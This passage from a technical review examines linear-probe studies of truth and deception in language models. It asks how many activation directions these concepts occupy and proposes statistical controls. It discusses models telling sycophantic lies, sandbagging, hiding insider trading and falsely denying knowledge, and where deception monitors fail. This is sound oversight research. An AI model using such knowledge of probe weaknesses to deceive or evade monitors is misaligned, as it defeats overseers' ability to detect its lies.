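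The peak also moved between sweeps and question sets. For Qwen2-7B on TruthfulQA, the main sweep peaked at five components. A second sweep of the same model and layer, using a simpler procedure, peaked at twelve. On three other question sets, the same model peaked at two, three and five. Cho and colleagues point out that the AUCs for eight and twelve components differ by less than the variation between folds. That is a fair defence of the description "low-dimensional", but it doesn't justify any particular number of dimensions.

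Cho and colleagues' erasure results show how much INLP can overstate the count. They used RLACE, which searches for the direction whose removal most impairs linear probes. Removing one such direction brought the AUC to between 0.48 and 0.51 in all five models they tested, while 32 rounds of INLP left it between 0.58 and 0.75. They acknowledge that neither result can distinguish one dimension from eight, and they base their causal claim on a different method, distributed alignment search.

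These results do not show that correctness is one-dimensional in these models. The sweep pools all the questions in a dataset, so it would miss directions that cancel between conditions. The component counts are compatible with one dimension or several.

### Redundant copies of the label

INLP can still test whether a label stays readable after a particular probe's direction is removed. If it does, the activations contain redundant readings of the label, like the weaker one along (−1, 4) in the example. This redundancy is useful for monitoring because if fine-tuning suppressed the direction that a deception monitor reads, a new monitor could be trained on another. For this purpose, a few rounds with high held-out accuracy are more useful than many rounds barely above chance.

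Redundant probes can make the same mistakes. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained deception probes on Mistral-Small-3.1-24B and tested them on four kinds of lies at two layers. INLP always scored close to ordinary logistic regression, such as 0.82 against 0.84 on lies about whether the model is human or an AI. Moustafa and colleagues interpret this as a sign of a "partly distributed representation". But the two methods also failed similarly. At the deeper layer, both had an AUROC of 0.31, well below chance, on wrong answers to hazardous questions. If INLP had found separate deception cues, some of them should have succeeded where the first probe failed. The similar failures are easier to explain if the probes detect much the same thing.

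### Controls that make the counts informative

The first control is to score every round on new texts. When there are more coordinates than training examples, a linear probe can usually separate the training data perfectly under any labels, even random ones. In GPT-2, Cho and colleagues found a training AUC of 1.00 before INLP and 0.94 after one round, while the AUC on new questions was below 0.8 from the start. Matched texts should stay on the same side of the split, as with split-half reliability.

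The second is to rerun the whole procedure, including any choice of layer or penalty, with shuffled labels. This gives the range of held-out accuracies that chance produces, and therefore a principled stopping point. It cannot test whether the concept has one dimension, because shuffling removes the concept. If the real run lasts longer than the shuffled ones, it has found some signal, but that signal could be a single direction.

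A test for more than one dimension needs comparison data in which the two classes differ by exactly one shift. To make it, the researcher subtracts the class mean from each activation, shuffles the labels among the residuals, and adds a fixed vector to those now labelled true. Both classes then have the same noise, with the covariance of the real activations, and differ only by that vector. The researcher runs the same INLP or PLS code, with the same sample size and penalty, on many such datasets. If the count from the real data falls within the range of simulated counts, it is not evidence for a second dimension.

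The estimated class-mean difference is too long to use unchanged as the added vector because it includes noise. In the example with 500 texts per class, its squared length would be about 25 instead of 9. The researcher can shorten the vector until the first probe's held-out AUC in the simulation matches its AUC on the real data. The vector's direction is noisy too, so it is worth repeating the simulation with estimates from different halves of the data.

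This comparison would show how to interpret the counts in *Caught in the Act*. If simulated one-direction data with Qwen 14B's covariance also took nearly 100 rounds, the count would not be evidence of how many dimensions deception occupies. If the simulated data took 30, the extra rounds in the real data would need an explanation, such as different directions for different subjects or a difference in covariance between honest and deceptive arguments. The same check would work for variants such as Stratified INLP, and it takes little extra work because it reuses activations the researcher has already collected.

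## What studies of truth have found

Marks and Tegmark (2023) are usually cited for the claim that language models represent truth along one direction. Levinstein and Herrmann had already shown that earlier truth probes failed on statements containing the word "not", which suggested that those probes were detecting something that merely accompanies truth. Much of the later work tries to explain failures like this one.

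### Transfer between topics, and the word "not"

Marks and Tegmark tested whether a probe trained on one kind of statement works on another. In LLaMA-2-13B and 70B, probes trained on number comparisons classified statements about the meanings of Spanish words with more than 95% accuracy. To rule out text likelihood as the explanation, they also trained probes on 10,000 nonfactual texts with likely or unlikely endings. These probes did worse than chance on some datasets, especially where true statements tend to be improbable.

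In Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, a second check asks how far the wording alone could explain such transfers. Garg trained classifiers on the words and short letter sequences in each statement, without any language model, and compared their accuracy with that of Marks and Tegmark's class-mean probes:

| Trained on | Tested on | Wording alone | Probe, 13B | Probe, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger than, smaller than | Spanish words | 49% | 97% | 97% |
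| Cities, negated cities | Negated Spanish words | 50% | 96% | 99% |
| Cities | Negated cities | 35% | 75% | 37% |
| Larger than | Smaller than | 0% | 7% | 55% |

The first two rows are strong evidence for a direction that carries over between topics, because a probe cannot rely on wording there. In both cases the training data included statements and their opposites. Without the opposites, transfer was unreliable, and the larger model was not consistently better.

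Wording alone predicts the truth of "larger than" statements with 99% accuracy (last row), presumably because statements that start with a high number are usually true. The same cue is always wrong for "smaller than" statements. This matters for the earlier LLaMA-2-13B result, where true and false statements separated in opposite directions for the two kinds of comparison. That pattern could be a single truth direction that changes sign, but it could equally be a direction for the size of the first number.

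Marks and Tegmark judged the angles between directions from plots of two datasets at a time, in one family of models, and did not try to count dimensions. They also acknowledge that simple, uncontroversial statements cannot separate truth from related properties such as being commonly believed.

### The general direction and the polarity direction

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler measured the effect of negation directly in *Truth is Universal* (2024). They used true and false statements on six topics, including cities, inventors and chemical elements, each in affirmative and negated versions. They modelled the activation of a statement in dataset i as

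x ≈ μᵢ + τt_G + τπt_P,

where μᵢ is the average activation of the dataset, τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and π is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. Least squares gives the two vectors, which are the general direction t_G and the polarity-sensitive direction t_P.

Under this model, the true-minus-false difference is 2(t_G + t_P) for affirmative statements and 2(t_G − t_P) for negated ones. A probe trained only on affirmative statements learns a mixture of t_G and t_P. On negated statements, the t_P part moves the probe's score the wrong way, which explains the failures that Levinstein and Herrmann found.

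Bürger and colleagues arrived at two dimensions using principal component analysis. They subtracted each dataset's mean, averaged its true and false statements separately, and analysed the averages from all the datasets together. If half the statements in dataset i are true, its two averages are δᵢ/2 and −δᵢ/2, so the analysis is equivalent to decomposing an uncentred contrast matrix. One component dominated for affirmative statements, and a second appeared when they added negated ones. They found this two-dimensional structure in Gemma-7B, LLaMA-2-13B, Mistral-7B and LLaMA-3-8B.

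They also built a classifier that was 94% accurate, both at telling true statements from false ones and at detecting lies in more realistic scenarios. It projects each activation onto t_G and onto a second direction that distinguishes affirmative from negated statements, then applies logistic regression to the two numbers. This is still a linear probe that uses a single direction, so the 94% accuracy is good evidence that t_G is useful but has no bearing on the number of dimensions.

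The evidence for a second direction is strong. This design had twelve conditions, so it could have revealed up to twelve directions, whereas the effective ranks in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* compare only two probe directions. Averaging removes most of the noise that differs between statements, and the result held in four models. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* found the same structure in a fifth model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. There, the general direction had an AUC of 0.954 on negated facts that an affirmative axis ranked almost entirely backwards.

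The evidence against a third direction is much weaker. Bürger and colleagues counted directions by the share of variance each component explained, without a null spectrum for comparison, so they could not say how large a direction they might have missed. Their conditions also differed mainly in topic and polarity. Two is therefore best read as a minimum for the layers they examined.

### Whether the general direction is elementary

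It is also unclear whether t_G is a single feature that the model uses or a combination of several. Suppose the activations contain a truth feature t and a perpendicular feature e, and that e matches truth in plain statements but has the opposite sign when a correct answer breaks an instruction. In a dataset of plain statements, nothing distinguishes e from truth, so the regression returns t + e as the general direction. When the correct answer breaks an instruction, the true-minus-false difference becomes t − e. Its dot product with the supposed general direction is

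(t + e)·(t − e) = ‖t‖² − ‖e‖²,

which is negative if e is longer than t. The probe would then invert, just as an affirmative-only probe does on negated statements.

von Klinski and colleagues, who include Bürger, observed an inversion like this in Llama-3.3-70B. They trained a probe on affirmative and negated statements about cities and Spanish words, then tested it on questions with a formatting instruction, such as a request to answer in square brackets. The correct answer ignored the instruction and the incorrect one followed it. The probe's AUROC was 0.070, and a version adapted to chat conversations scored 0.105. Both probes did well when truth conflicted with likelihood instead, at 0.982 and 1.000.

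Balancing affirmative and negated statements is therefore not enough to isolate truth. The probe may have combined features that the model represents separately, so the experiment doesn't prove that the model's own truth feature is composite. But compliance, much like polarity, seems able to reverse a probe when the training data hold it constant. Adding compliance to a crossed design could raise the contrast dimension to three.

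A single direction can still handle both factors. Von Klinski and colleagues added a third topic and examples in which the system prompt required the wrong answer, and the resulting linear probe scored 1.000 on the compliance test.

### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lying

Ying and colleagues covered a wider range of conditions, distinguishing five types of truth: definitional ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. The first four have about 1,200 statements each, which Gemini 3 Pro generated in true and false versions. The ethical set has 4,000 short descriptions of behaviour, each followed by a moral verdict.

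They also built two datasets of lies. For sycophantic lies, the model first answers a science question, then sees it again with a message from a supposed expert who prefers a different answer. If the model switches to the expert's answer, the switch counts as a lie. They matched each lie with a case where the expert prefers the model's original answer and the model keeps it. The model agrees with the expert in both cases, so the label cannot be inferred from agreement. For expectation-inverted lies, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. The user therefore expects false statements, so true ones count as lies.

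In Llama-3.3-70B, each probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own domain. The probes for the five types of truth also worked well on one another's domains, but their AUROC fell to about 0.55 on the two kinds of lies. A probe trained on expectation-inverted lies scored about 0.28 on the five types of truth. A probe trained on all seven domains did about as well on each as the best individual probes.

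The score of 0.28 understates the transfer because it depends on how the researchers define honesty. If they had labelled the expectation-inverted statements by literal truth, the score would have been 0.72, which is moderate transfer. Relabelling a whole condition only changes the sign of one row of the contrast matrix, so it cannot affect the contrast dimension. For sycophantic lies, reversing the labels would only change the score from 0.55 to 0.45, so the two directions do seem to have little in common.

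Sycophantic lies were also closer to other falsehoods before post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant. Probes for four of the truth types scored 0.74 on sycophancy in the base versions of Llama 70B and 8B, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. In two Qwen models, a similar difference appeared only when the penalty on large probe weights was 10,000 times stronger, so part of the pattern may depend on how the researchers fit the probe.

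### How one direction can work in every domain

Ying and colleagues conclude that a domain-general truth direction exists and that probes trained on one domain fail to find it. They are right in the sense that a probe can read truth along one direction in every domain, but this does not show that the domains share a component.

Let δ₁, …, δ_K be the true-minus-false differences in K domains. A direction w works in all of them if every product w·δₖ is positive and large compared with the noise along w. If the differences are linearly independent, some w makes all K products equal to one, because this sets only K conditions on a vector with thousands of coordinates. Whether that w works then depends only on the noise along it.

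Suppose the true-false differences in seven domains are perpendicular to each other, each with length 7, and the noise has variance 1 in every direction. A probe trained on one domain has an AUC of almost 1.00 there and 0.50 in the other six. Now let w be the sum of the seven differences. Its dot product with each difference is 49, and its length is 7√7 = 18.5, so it separates true from false by 49/18.5 = 2.65 standard deviations in every domain, which gives an AUC of 0.97. One direction can therefore work well in all seven domains even when the contrast dimension is seven.

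Broad and narrow directions can also coexist. Suppose the difference in domain k is g + sₖ, where g is common to all domains and sₖ is specific to one. A probe trained on all domains together can rely mostly on g. A probe trained on domain k alone uses both parts, and a new probe can still read sₖ after g is removed. The good transfer among the five truth types suggests that they share a component, but the results for sycophancy fit either account. Ying and colleagues suggest that the universal direction may be a superposition of narrower ones, partly because steering along it did not make answers more truthful.

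### Directions left after erasure

Ying and colleagues developed Stratified INLP to look for broad and narrow directions separately. It applies iterative nullspace projection first to all domains together, then to smaller groups of domains, and finally to each domain alone. They extracted five directions common to all domains, three for the four truth types other than ethical, six for definitional, empirical and fictional truth, and four for each individual domain. The first general direction's accuracy ranged from 0.85 on logical claims to 1.00 on an insider-trading benchmark.

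The researchers chose how many rounds to run, so the numbers five, three, six and four are not estimates of dimension. As shown earlier, several perpendicular probes can all be accurate even when the classes differ by a single shift. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that INLP is not ideal for erasure and use it only to find directions.

The last stage is more informative because its directions were accurate in their own domains but close to chance elsewhere. Leftovers of one common shift should have worked in other domains too. The directions could still reflect the wording of a particular dataset. Gemini produced the false claims by altering true ones, sometimes by inserting "not", so some words may be more common in false claims. Garg's wording-only classifiers would be a good check for this.

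A second experiment used LEACE to erase the label from one type of truth at a time. New probes then scored at chance on the erased type but were still perfect on the types they were trained on. If all types had the same true-minus-false difference, erasing it for one would have erased it for all. Transfer among the remaining types became uneven, with probes still transferring between some pairs and failing completely between others.

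This is the best evidence in the study for a contrast dimension above one, though it doesn't establish the exact dimension. Sampling error is the main concern, because an erasure computed from about 1,200 statements leaves part of a common shift behind. The drop to chance on the erased type would ease this concern if Ying and colleagues measured it on statements they had not used to compute the erasure. Simulating domains with one common shift would show whether sampling error could explain the result.

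### Layer, task and prompt

Poulis and colleagues varied how hard the statements were to judge. Their nine tasks include single facts about cities, negations, counting how many listed cities are in a country, and arithmetic with up to three operations. They tested four Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, and the results here are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

A probe trained on plain city statements was almost perfect on them from layer 4 onwards, but its AUROC on the negated versions was close to zero from layers 4 to 10. By the middle layers it did well on both, which fits the shift from the polarity direction to the general one described earlier. High accuracy on the training task at a given layer therefore doesn't show that the probe is tracking truth there, because it may be tracking something that negation reverses.

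Probes could read the truth of arithmetic, and of statements that require counting across five or six cities, only at much later layers than the truth of simple facts. Even so, a probe trained on one-operation arithmetic at layer 25 had an average AUROC of 0.96 on simple facts, negations and conjunctions, and 1.00 when the prompt asked the model to judge correctness. A probe trained on two-operation arithmetic transferred weakly without such a prompt but reached 0.96 with one. So the prompt can change whether two tasks appear to share a direction.

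Probes transferred poorly to harder tasks. A probe trained on counting across two cities scored 0.57 on counting across five, while a probe trained on the five-city task scored 0.82. A probe trained on two-operation arithmetic scored below 0.65 on three operations.

These failures are weaker evidence for separate truth directions than they seem. With one of the prompts, even a probe trained on three-operation arithmetic scored only 0.59 on its own task. The test set had 300 equations, so an uninformative probe's score would have a standard error of about 0.03. There was little truth information for any probe to find, perhaps because the model could not solve the problems. Poulis and colleagues did not analyse the model's answers, so they cannot tell whether the judgement was missing or stored along another direction. The five-city task is better evidence because truth was readable there,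 although both probe directions would be noisy with 1,400 training statements and 4,096 coordinates.

### Consistency across models

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, argue that truth directions become more consistent as models become more capable. They trained four kinds of probes on affirmative statements about each of the six topics that Bürger and colleagues used, and tested them on the negated versions. The number of topics on which the probes succeeded varied by model:

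| Model | Topics out of six |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat | 0 |
| Llama-2-13B, base and chat | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruct | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruct | 6 |

A topic counts as a success if its AUROC is above 0.5, so 0.51 counts the same as 0.99. The choice of layer makes this threshold especially fragile. For Llama-3.1-8B, Bao and colleagues used layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues found that the general and polarity directions explained about equal shares of the truth-related variance in city statements. Equal shares mean that the affirmative and negated differences are perpendicular, so a class-mean probe for one has an expected AUROC of 0.5 on the other. Small deviations from a right angle would then decide which topics pass, and the same model might pass on all six a few layers later.

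The trend across models may still be real, and Marks and Tegmark also found more general truth directions in larger models. But their 70B probe for statements about cities scored 37% on negated versions of those statements, compared with 75% for the 13B probe. Comparing models using only one layer from each mixes the effect of capability with the effect of layer depth.

A model can have information about the truth of negated statements even when a probe fails to transfer to them. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) compared six open-weight base models with their post-trained versions on statements with and without negation. Linear probes decoded truth at or near the highest possible accuracy in every model, even though several base models did not use this information in their answers.

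Bao and colleagues also trained probes on affirmative and negated statements together and tested them on pairs of statements joined by "and" or "or". In Llama-3.1-8B, every probe scored above 0.5 on every topic, and scores were higher for "and" on three of the six topics. As a control, they gave the model random weights and trained probes on statements about animals, and the AUROC fell from 1.00 to between 0.50 and 0.58. This shows that the information comes from the model's training, but the control can't provide a comparison for the number of dimensions, because a random model contains no concept to measure.

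Results on question answering support a widely shared truth direction. Of the answers sampled from Llama-3.1-8B on trivia questions, 55% were correct. A probe trained only on simple statements accepted 80% of the answers, and 64% of those were correct, which implies that only about 20% of the rejected answers were correct. On MMLU, probes trained on simple statements generally ranked answers better than probes trained on MMLU itself. This would be surprising if exam questions had their own truth direction that was both strong and easy to estimate.

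### Whether dimension depends on knowledge

Vicidomini claims that truth takes up more dimensions when a model doesn't know the facts. The argument again rests on a comparison of the leading singular direction of the paired differences (the axis) with a full linear probe, this time on different sets of facts in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

| Data | Pairs | AUC of the axis | AUC of the probe | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
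| Well-known facts | 45 | 0.938 | 0.989 | 0.051 |
| CounterFact | 250 | 0.792 | 0.854 | 0.062 |
| CounterFact and TruthfulQA mixed | 250 | 0.638 | 0.841 | 0.203 |

The model correctly completed only 32% of 200 sampled CounterFact prompts. Vicidomini infers that truth is concentrated along one direction for familiar facts and spread more widely for unfamiliar ones. On this account, the gap is larger for the mixture because the truth direction also varies with the material, and a full probe can combine several directions.

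However, the full probe also uses a single direction, so the gap shows only that the leading singular direction was not the best one. A single probe direction in fact worked well on both kinds of material, scoring 0.841 on the mixed data, close to the 0.854 on CounterFact alone.

A weaker signal can also widen the gap, even when the concept has only one dimension. Suppose, in a one-dimensional example, that the two statements in every pair differ by the same shift plus noise. Each statement's noise is independent and has variance 1 in each of 1,536 coordinates, the width of Qwen2.5-1.5B. The researcher has 200 training pairs, as in five-fold cross-validation with 250. If the shift has length 3, the formulas from the earlier sections give an AUC of 0.98 for the leading singular direction and 0.99 for the average difference, which uses the labels. If the shift has length 2, they give 0.80 and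 0.88, so the gap grows from less than 0.01 to 0.08. Unfamiliar facts may therefore widen the gap just by producing shorter shifts.

The difference in gaps that Vicidomini attributes to knowledge is also tiny, at 0.011 (0.062 − 0.051). An AUC of 0.938 from 45 pairs has a standard error of about 0.03, which is larger than that difference. The study's permutation test does not compare the gaps.

Results from 14 models do not support the claim either. Vicidomini reports that within each model family, the gap shrinks as the share of known facts rises. This holds for the two Llama 3.2 models and roughly for the five Qwen models, but in the Granite family the gap rose slightly, from 0.144 to 0.150, as the share of known facts went from 26% to 34%. The base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2b had similar shares of known facts, 36% and 34%, but gaps of 0.098 and 0.007. Across all 14 models,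 the correlation between the share of known facts and the gap is about −0.07.

The 33 categories of fact in the same study offer a better way to test the idea, since their truth axes seem to differ systematically. A researcher could build one contrast matrix from facts the model completes correctly and another from facts it gets wrong, with the same categories and number of pairs in each. If unfamiliar facts occupy more dimensions, the second matrix should have more singular values above its own null spectrum. The researcher would also have to use the planted-direction check to confirm that the test was equally sensitive for both matrices, since a weaker signal could hide directions among the unfamiliar facts.

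## What studies of deception have found

The truth of a statement depends only on the facts, but whether it is deceptive also depends on what the model believes, what it intends and what it has been instructed to do. Deception datasets usually vary several of these together, along with topic and wording. A second direction may therefore represent something about the scenario rather than deception, even if it exceeds every noise threshold.

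A reply's wording alone can nearly predict whether it is labeled a lie. Liars' Bench, a collection of lies and honest replies written by four open models, includes the false denials of hazardous knowledge discussed earlier. In that dataset, 125 of Llama-3.3-70B's 139 lies deny knowing the answer, compared with 135 of its 2,000 honest replies. As Al Zami and colleagues point out, checking whether a reply denies knowledge gives an AUROC of 0.916 without reading any activations.

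### The standard probes and test sets

Many deception studies build on the probes and test sets in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025), by Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues at Apollo Research. Their best-known probe uses instruction pairs. A system prompt tells the model to be honest or dishonest, and the researchers insert the same true fact as its reply in both cases. They train a logistic regression on the reply's activations, leaving out the last five tokens so that the model could still finish the sentence truthfully or falsely. They then test the probe on scenarios such as one in which a trading agent hides its use of inside information.

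The label "deceptive" means something different in each dataset. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, distinguish deception defined by context from deception defined by content. In the AI Liar test set, each of 27 scenarios appears twice with the same question and answer, and only the background information makes one version deceptive. In the Roleplaying set, the scenario and question stay the same and the answer changes. The average difference between paired examples therefore includes the effect of the background information in AI Liar, of the answer's wording in Roleplaying, and of the instruction in the training pairs. A contrast matrix with these three average differences as rows could have rank three even if the model represented deception along one direction.

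Von Klinski and colleagues showed that an instruction-pair probe can depend heavily on the system prompt. They collected false answers from Llama-3.3-70B while it played characters such as a flat-earther, and true answers from the same model as an ordinary assistant. The instruction-pair probe separated the two with an AUROC of 0.862. When the researchers placed both kinds of answer after the character's prompt, its AUROC fell to 0.438. The AUROC of a probe trained on role-play fell less, from 0.941 to 0.819.

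Instructed and uninstructed deception seem to share a component. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, Luikham (2026) computed a direction for each in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The cosine between them was 0.52 for fabrications and 0.44 for omissions, compared with about 0.011 for random directions. The cosine rose when Luikham projected out the direction that separates the two settings, so part of the difference came from the setting. Luikham reports no split-half reliabilities, so estimation noise could explain some of the remaining difference. *Rift* (2026) also reports a shared component, finding that a probe trained on Qwen models detects deception in two other model families once the activations are in a comparable form.

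In Luikham's study, probes trained on spontaneous deception scored 0.999 on instructed deception, while the best probe trained on instructed deception scored 0.918 on spontaneous deception. This gap could arise without an extra dimension, because instructed deception may be easier to separate. If noise is equal in all directions, a probe that has a cosine of 0.5 with the best direction keeps half the separation between the classes. Its AUROC would be 0.998 if the classes were eight standard deviations apart along the best direction, but 0.86 if they were three apart.

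### Matching probes to types of deception

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues argue in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) that no single probe can detect every kind of deception. They trained 2,000 instruction-pair probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the system prompts, the facts, the layer and the tokens. The choice of system prompts explained 70.6% of the variance in performance, compared with 2.7% for the layer, 2.5% for the facts and 0.6% for the tokens. On Llama-3.3-70B, the choice of system prompts explained 71.0%.

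These percentages do not show that deception has several directions. If one pair of prompts produced a better probe than another on every test set, prompts could explain all the variance even though the same direction was best everywhere. Evidence for several directions would require an interaction, where different prompts work best on different test sets. The small effect of the facts is also weaker evidence than it seems for the paper's view that the probes detect intent rather than content. Both members of a training pair contain the same fact, so the facts cannot predict the label.

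Natarajan and colleagues looked for such an interaction by writing prompts for 16 types of deception, including white lies, concealment and forgery. They tested the resulting probes on ten datasets:

| Probe | Data used to choose it | Mean AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Default prompts | none | 0.689 |
| Best single probe | 150 examples from three of the ten datasets | 0.721 |
| Best deception-type probe for each dataset | that dataset's own test results | 0.797 |

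The best single probe scored 0.032 higher than the default, while choosing a separate probe for each dataset raised the score by 0.108. The second figure is an upper bound because the researchers chose each probe after seeing its score.

### How much of the gain is selection

The highest of 16 noisy probe scores tends to overstate that probe's true performance. Suppose all 16 probes have a true AUC of 0.70, and a dataset has 100 honest and 100 deceptive replies. Each measured AUC then has a standard error of about 0.037. If the errors were independent, the highest score would average 0.065 above 0.70, but they are correlated because every probe scores the same replies. With an error correlation of 0.5 the excess is about 0.046, and with 0.85 it is about 0.025. These correlations roughly match those between the scores of similar probes in the study.

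By this estimate, selection noise could account for a quarter to two-fifths of the 0.108 if the probes were equally good, and less if some were clearly better than others. The risk is greatest for AI Liar, which has only 54 examples and a standard error of about 0.07.

Natarajan and colleagues provide evidence that the rankings are not just noise. They repeatedly split each dataset in half and chose the best probe on one half. That probe also ranked first on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6% expected by chance. They do not report its average AUC gain on the other half, which would be the most direct estimate of the gain without selection noise. Even that estimate would include any advantage from the dataset's particular scenarios, since both halves share them.

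One dataset also has a large influence on the average. On lies about well-known facts told under pressure, the default probe scored 0.374 and the best alternative 0.697, a difference that accounts for 0.032 of the 0.108 average gain. The default probe was worse than chance, perhaps because it scores a truthful answer as deceptive when the model's role calls for a lie. In one example, it flagged a company spokesperson's honest admission. Avoiding that mistake is useful, but the alternative probe may do so by removing a cue about roles instead of finding a new direction for deception.

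A test on artificial data, with the type of deception known in advance, supports matching more modestly. The matched probe ranked among the top three for 8 of the 16 types, compared with three expected from random rankings, and beat the default probe on 12. Many unmatched probes also did well on several types, which Natarajan and colleagues take as a sign of a shared signal.

The 16 directions also differ because their prompts use different words. With only one prompt pair per type, a researcher cannot separate the effect of the type from the effect of its wording. The paper groups the deception probes into four clusters by the correlation between their scores, but this doesn't establish the number of dimensions either, because the number of clusters depends on where the researcher cuts the clustering tree, and noisy probes for the same direction can also have weakly correlated scores.

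### Useful coordinates of role-play data

Yoo and Skapars computed the top 100 principal components of Llama-3.1-8B's activations on role-play scenarios, then searched for the ones that helped a role-play probe work on other tests. The search started with no components and repeatedly added the one that most improved the AUROC on labelled examples from the target test, stopping when no addition improved the score by more than 0.001. On average, it kept 15 components for reports about insider trading, 8 for a follow-up question about the trade, and 14 for sandbagging.

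The resulting scores on held-out examples were 0.93 for the reports and 0.83 for sandbagging. Probes trained on the target data did only slightly better, at 0.94 and 0.87.

These numbers count useful coordinates of the role-play data. Suppose deception shifts the first three principal components by 2 each, and a cue such as a defensive tone shifts the fourth by 3. In the target test the cue is reversed:

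- Role-play data: (2, 2, 2, 3)
- Target test: (2, 2, 2, −3)

With unit noise, a class-mean probe trained on the role-play data scores 0.68 on the target. The score rises to 0.92 when the probe uses only the first component, 0.98 with the first two, and 0.99 with the first three. The search would therefore keep three components, although deception is a shift along the single direction (1, 1, 1). If one axis pointed in that direction, the search would keep only one component. The contrast matrix for these two datasets has rank two, but the second direction is the cue.

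A component's variance rank did not predict whether it would help, because topic and style can produce high-variance components that do not transfer. Of the 13 components selected for the insider-trading reports on the full dataset, two were among the 13 with the most variance, which is about how many would be expected if 13 were drawn at random from 100.

The selected sets also overlap little. No component appears in all three, and five appear in two. Random sets of the same sizes would share about four. The small overlap gives no support for a common deception subspace of 8 to 15 dimensions. It does not prove that each test needs its own directions, because different sets may work equally well.

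Yoo and Skapars also chose components without target labels, by asking a language model to describe each component from its most extreme examples and rate how well it would generalise. The 19 highest-rated components raised the score from 0.71 to 0.88 on insider-trading reports, but only from 0.61 to 0.66 on sandbagging. This suggests that the original probe relied partly on cues specific to the role-play data.

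Reducing the number of coordinates does not reliably improve transfer between deception datasets, and the choice of direction has mattered more. Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, built three components from the activations of a model playing honest and deceptive characters. In Llama 3.2-3B, probes restricted to these components transferred better between most pairs of datasets. When Al Zami and colleagues tried the same method on Llama-3.3-70B, the mean transfer score was 0.639, compared with 0.732 for probes on the full activations. A single direction built from a larger set of characters reached 0.916, but the equivalent direction failed on Qwen2.5-72B.

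### More flexible probes

Moustafa and colleagues compared several kinds of probe on four Liars' Bench datasets. They trained each on 1,000 examples from DolusChat, a separate dataset of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations. The results for Mistral-Small-3.1-24B include the average over all four datasets and two layers, along with two of the datasets at the deeper layer:

| Probe | Average AUROC | Lies about being human or AI | False denials of hazardous knowledge |
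|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.47 | 0.84 | 0.13 |
| Two-dimensional truth subspace | 0.48 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| INLP | 0.47 | 0.82 | 0.15 |
| Quadratic | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.12 |
| Class-mean difference | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.19 |

The two-dimensional probe's advantage is only 0.01, and the study includes no significance tests. If the probe's last step is linear, like that of the classifier by Bürger and colleagues, its output still depends on one direction, so even a large gain would not show that two directions are necessary.

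Although the quadratic probe can respond to several directions, its low score is not evidence that the feature has only one dimension. The probe has more parameters to fit from the same 1,000 examples, and its ranking changed with the model. In Gemma-2-27B, it had the highest average of the five probes, about 0.55 compared with 0.50 for logistic regression.

Some failures are also more informative than the averages show. The logistic probe's AUROC of 0.13 means that it separates honest replies from false denials well, but usually scores the honest replies as more deceptive. Moustafa and colleagues conclude that the model represents fabrications and these denials in opposite ways. A simpler explanation is that the probe responds to wording. If it has learned to associate lies with confident, specific claims, it would rank "I do not know" as honest whether or not the model knows the answer.

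Probes trained within each dataset averaged 0.93, so the activations contained information about the labels. But those activations were taken after a follow-up question about deception, so this does not show how much information was present in the original replies. Training on a mixture of lie types did not help either, as the full DolusChat mixture was not the best training set for any dataset at either layer.

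### Three explanations for failed transfer

A probe can fail on a new kind of lie because the model represents the two kinds along different directions. It can also fail because the training data mix one shared direction with surface cues, or because the researcher has too little data to estimate that direction well. All three can produce low cosines and poor transfer, but they predict different results in further tests:

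| Test | Several deception directions | One direction mixed with cues | One direction, poorly estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on new examples of the training type | high | high | also low |
| More training data of the same kind | transfer levels off | transfer levels off | transfer keeps improving |
| Training data in which the cues no longer predict the label | transfer stays poor | transfer recovers | little change |
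| Scores far below 0.5 across repeated samples | possible | possible | not expected |
| Contrast matrix after balancing the cues | at least two directions | one direction | one direction, if detectable |

The third column assumes that both kinds of lie are equally easy to separate. Poor estimation of the probe's direction could matter a lot in Yoo and Skapars' experiment, which had 59 honest and 172 deceptive training examples. If deception were a shift of length 3 in 4,096 coordinates with unit noise, a class-mean probe trained on that many examples would score 0.74, while the ideal direction would score 0.98. But the probe would also score 0.74 on new role-play examples. Real noise is less uniform, so the useful comparison is between the probe's actual scores on new examples from each domain.

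Some published failures cannot be due to estimation noise alone. Ying and colleagues' factual-truth probes failed on sycophantic lies but worked well on new statements of the kind they were trained on. Noise also cannot easily explain why five different probes all scored between 0.12 and 0.19 on false denials. A noisy estimate of the right direction should usually score above 0.5, and errors from noise should not all point the same way.

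The best evidence for surface cues comes from changing the training data. Von Klinski and colleagues trained a probe partly on instructions to answer wrongly. When both kinds of answer followed the character's prompt, this probe scored 0.976, compared with 0.885 for a similar probe trained without those examples. Neither probe had seen any role-play in training. The cues therefore explain part of the earlier failure when deception means stating something false, but this result does not cover replies that mislead without a false statement.

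A probe trained on all kinds of lie together can succeed whether or not the lies share a direction, so it cannot distinguish the three explanations. Comparing probes from two halves of one dataset helps only to check for noise. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) compare cosines within and between datasets of hallucinations, and suggest that the differences reflect the type of hallucination. However, both halves of a dataset share its wording and format, so high agreement between them could equally come from a surface cue.

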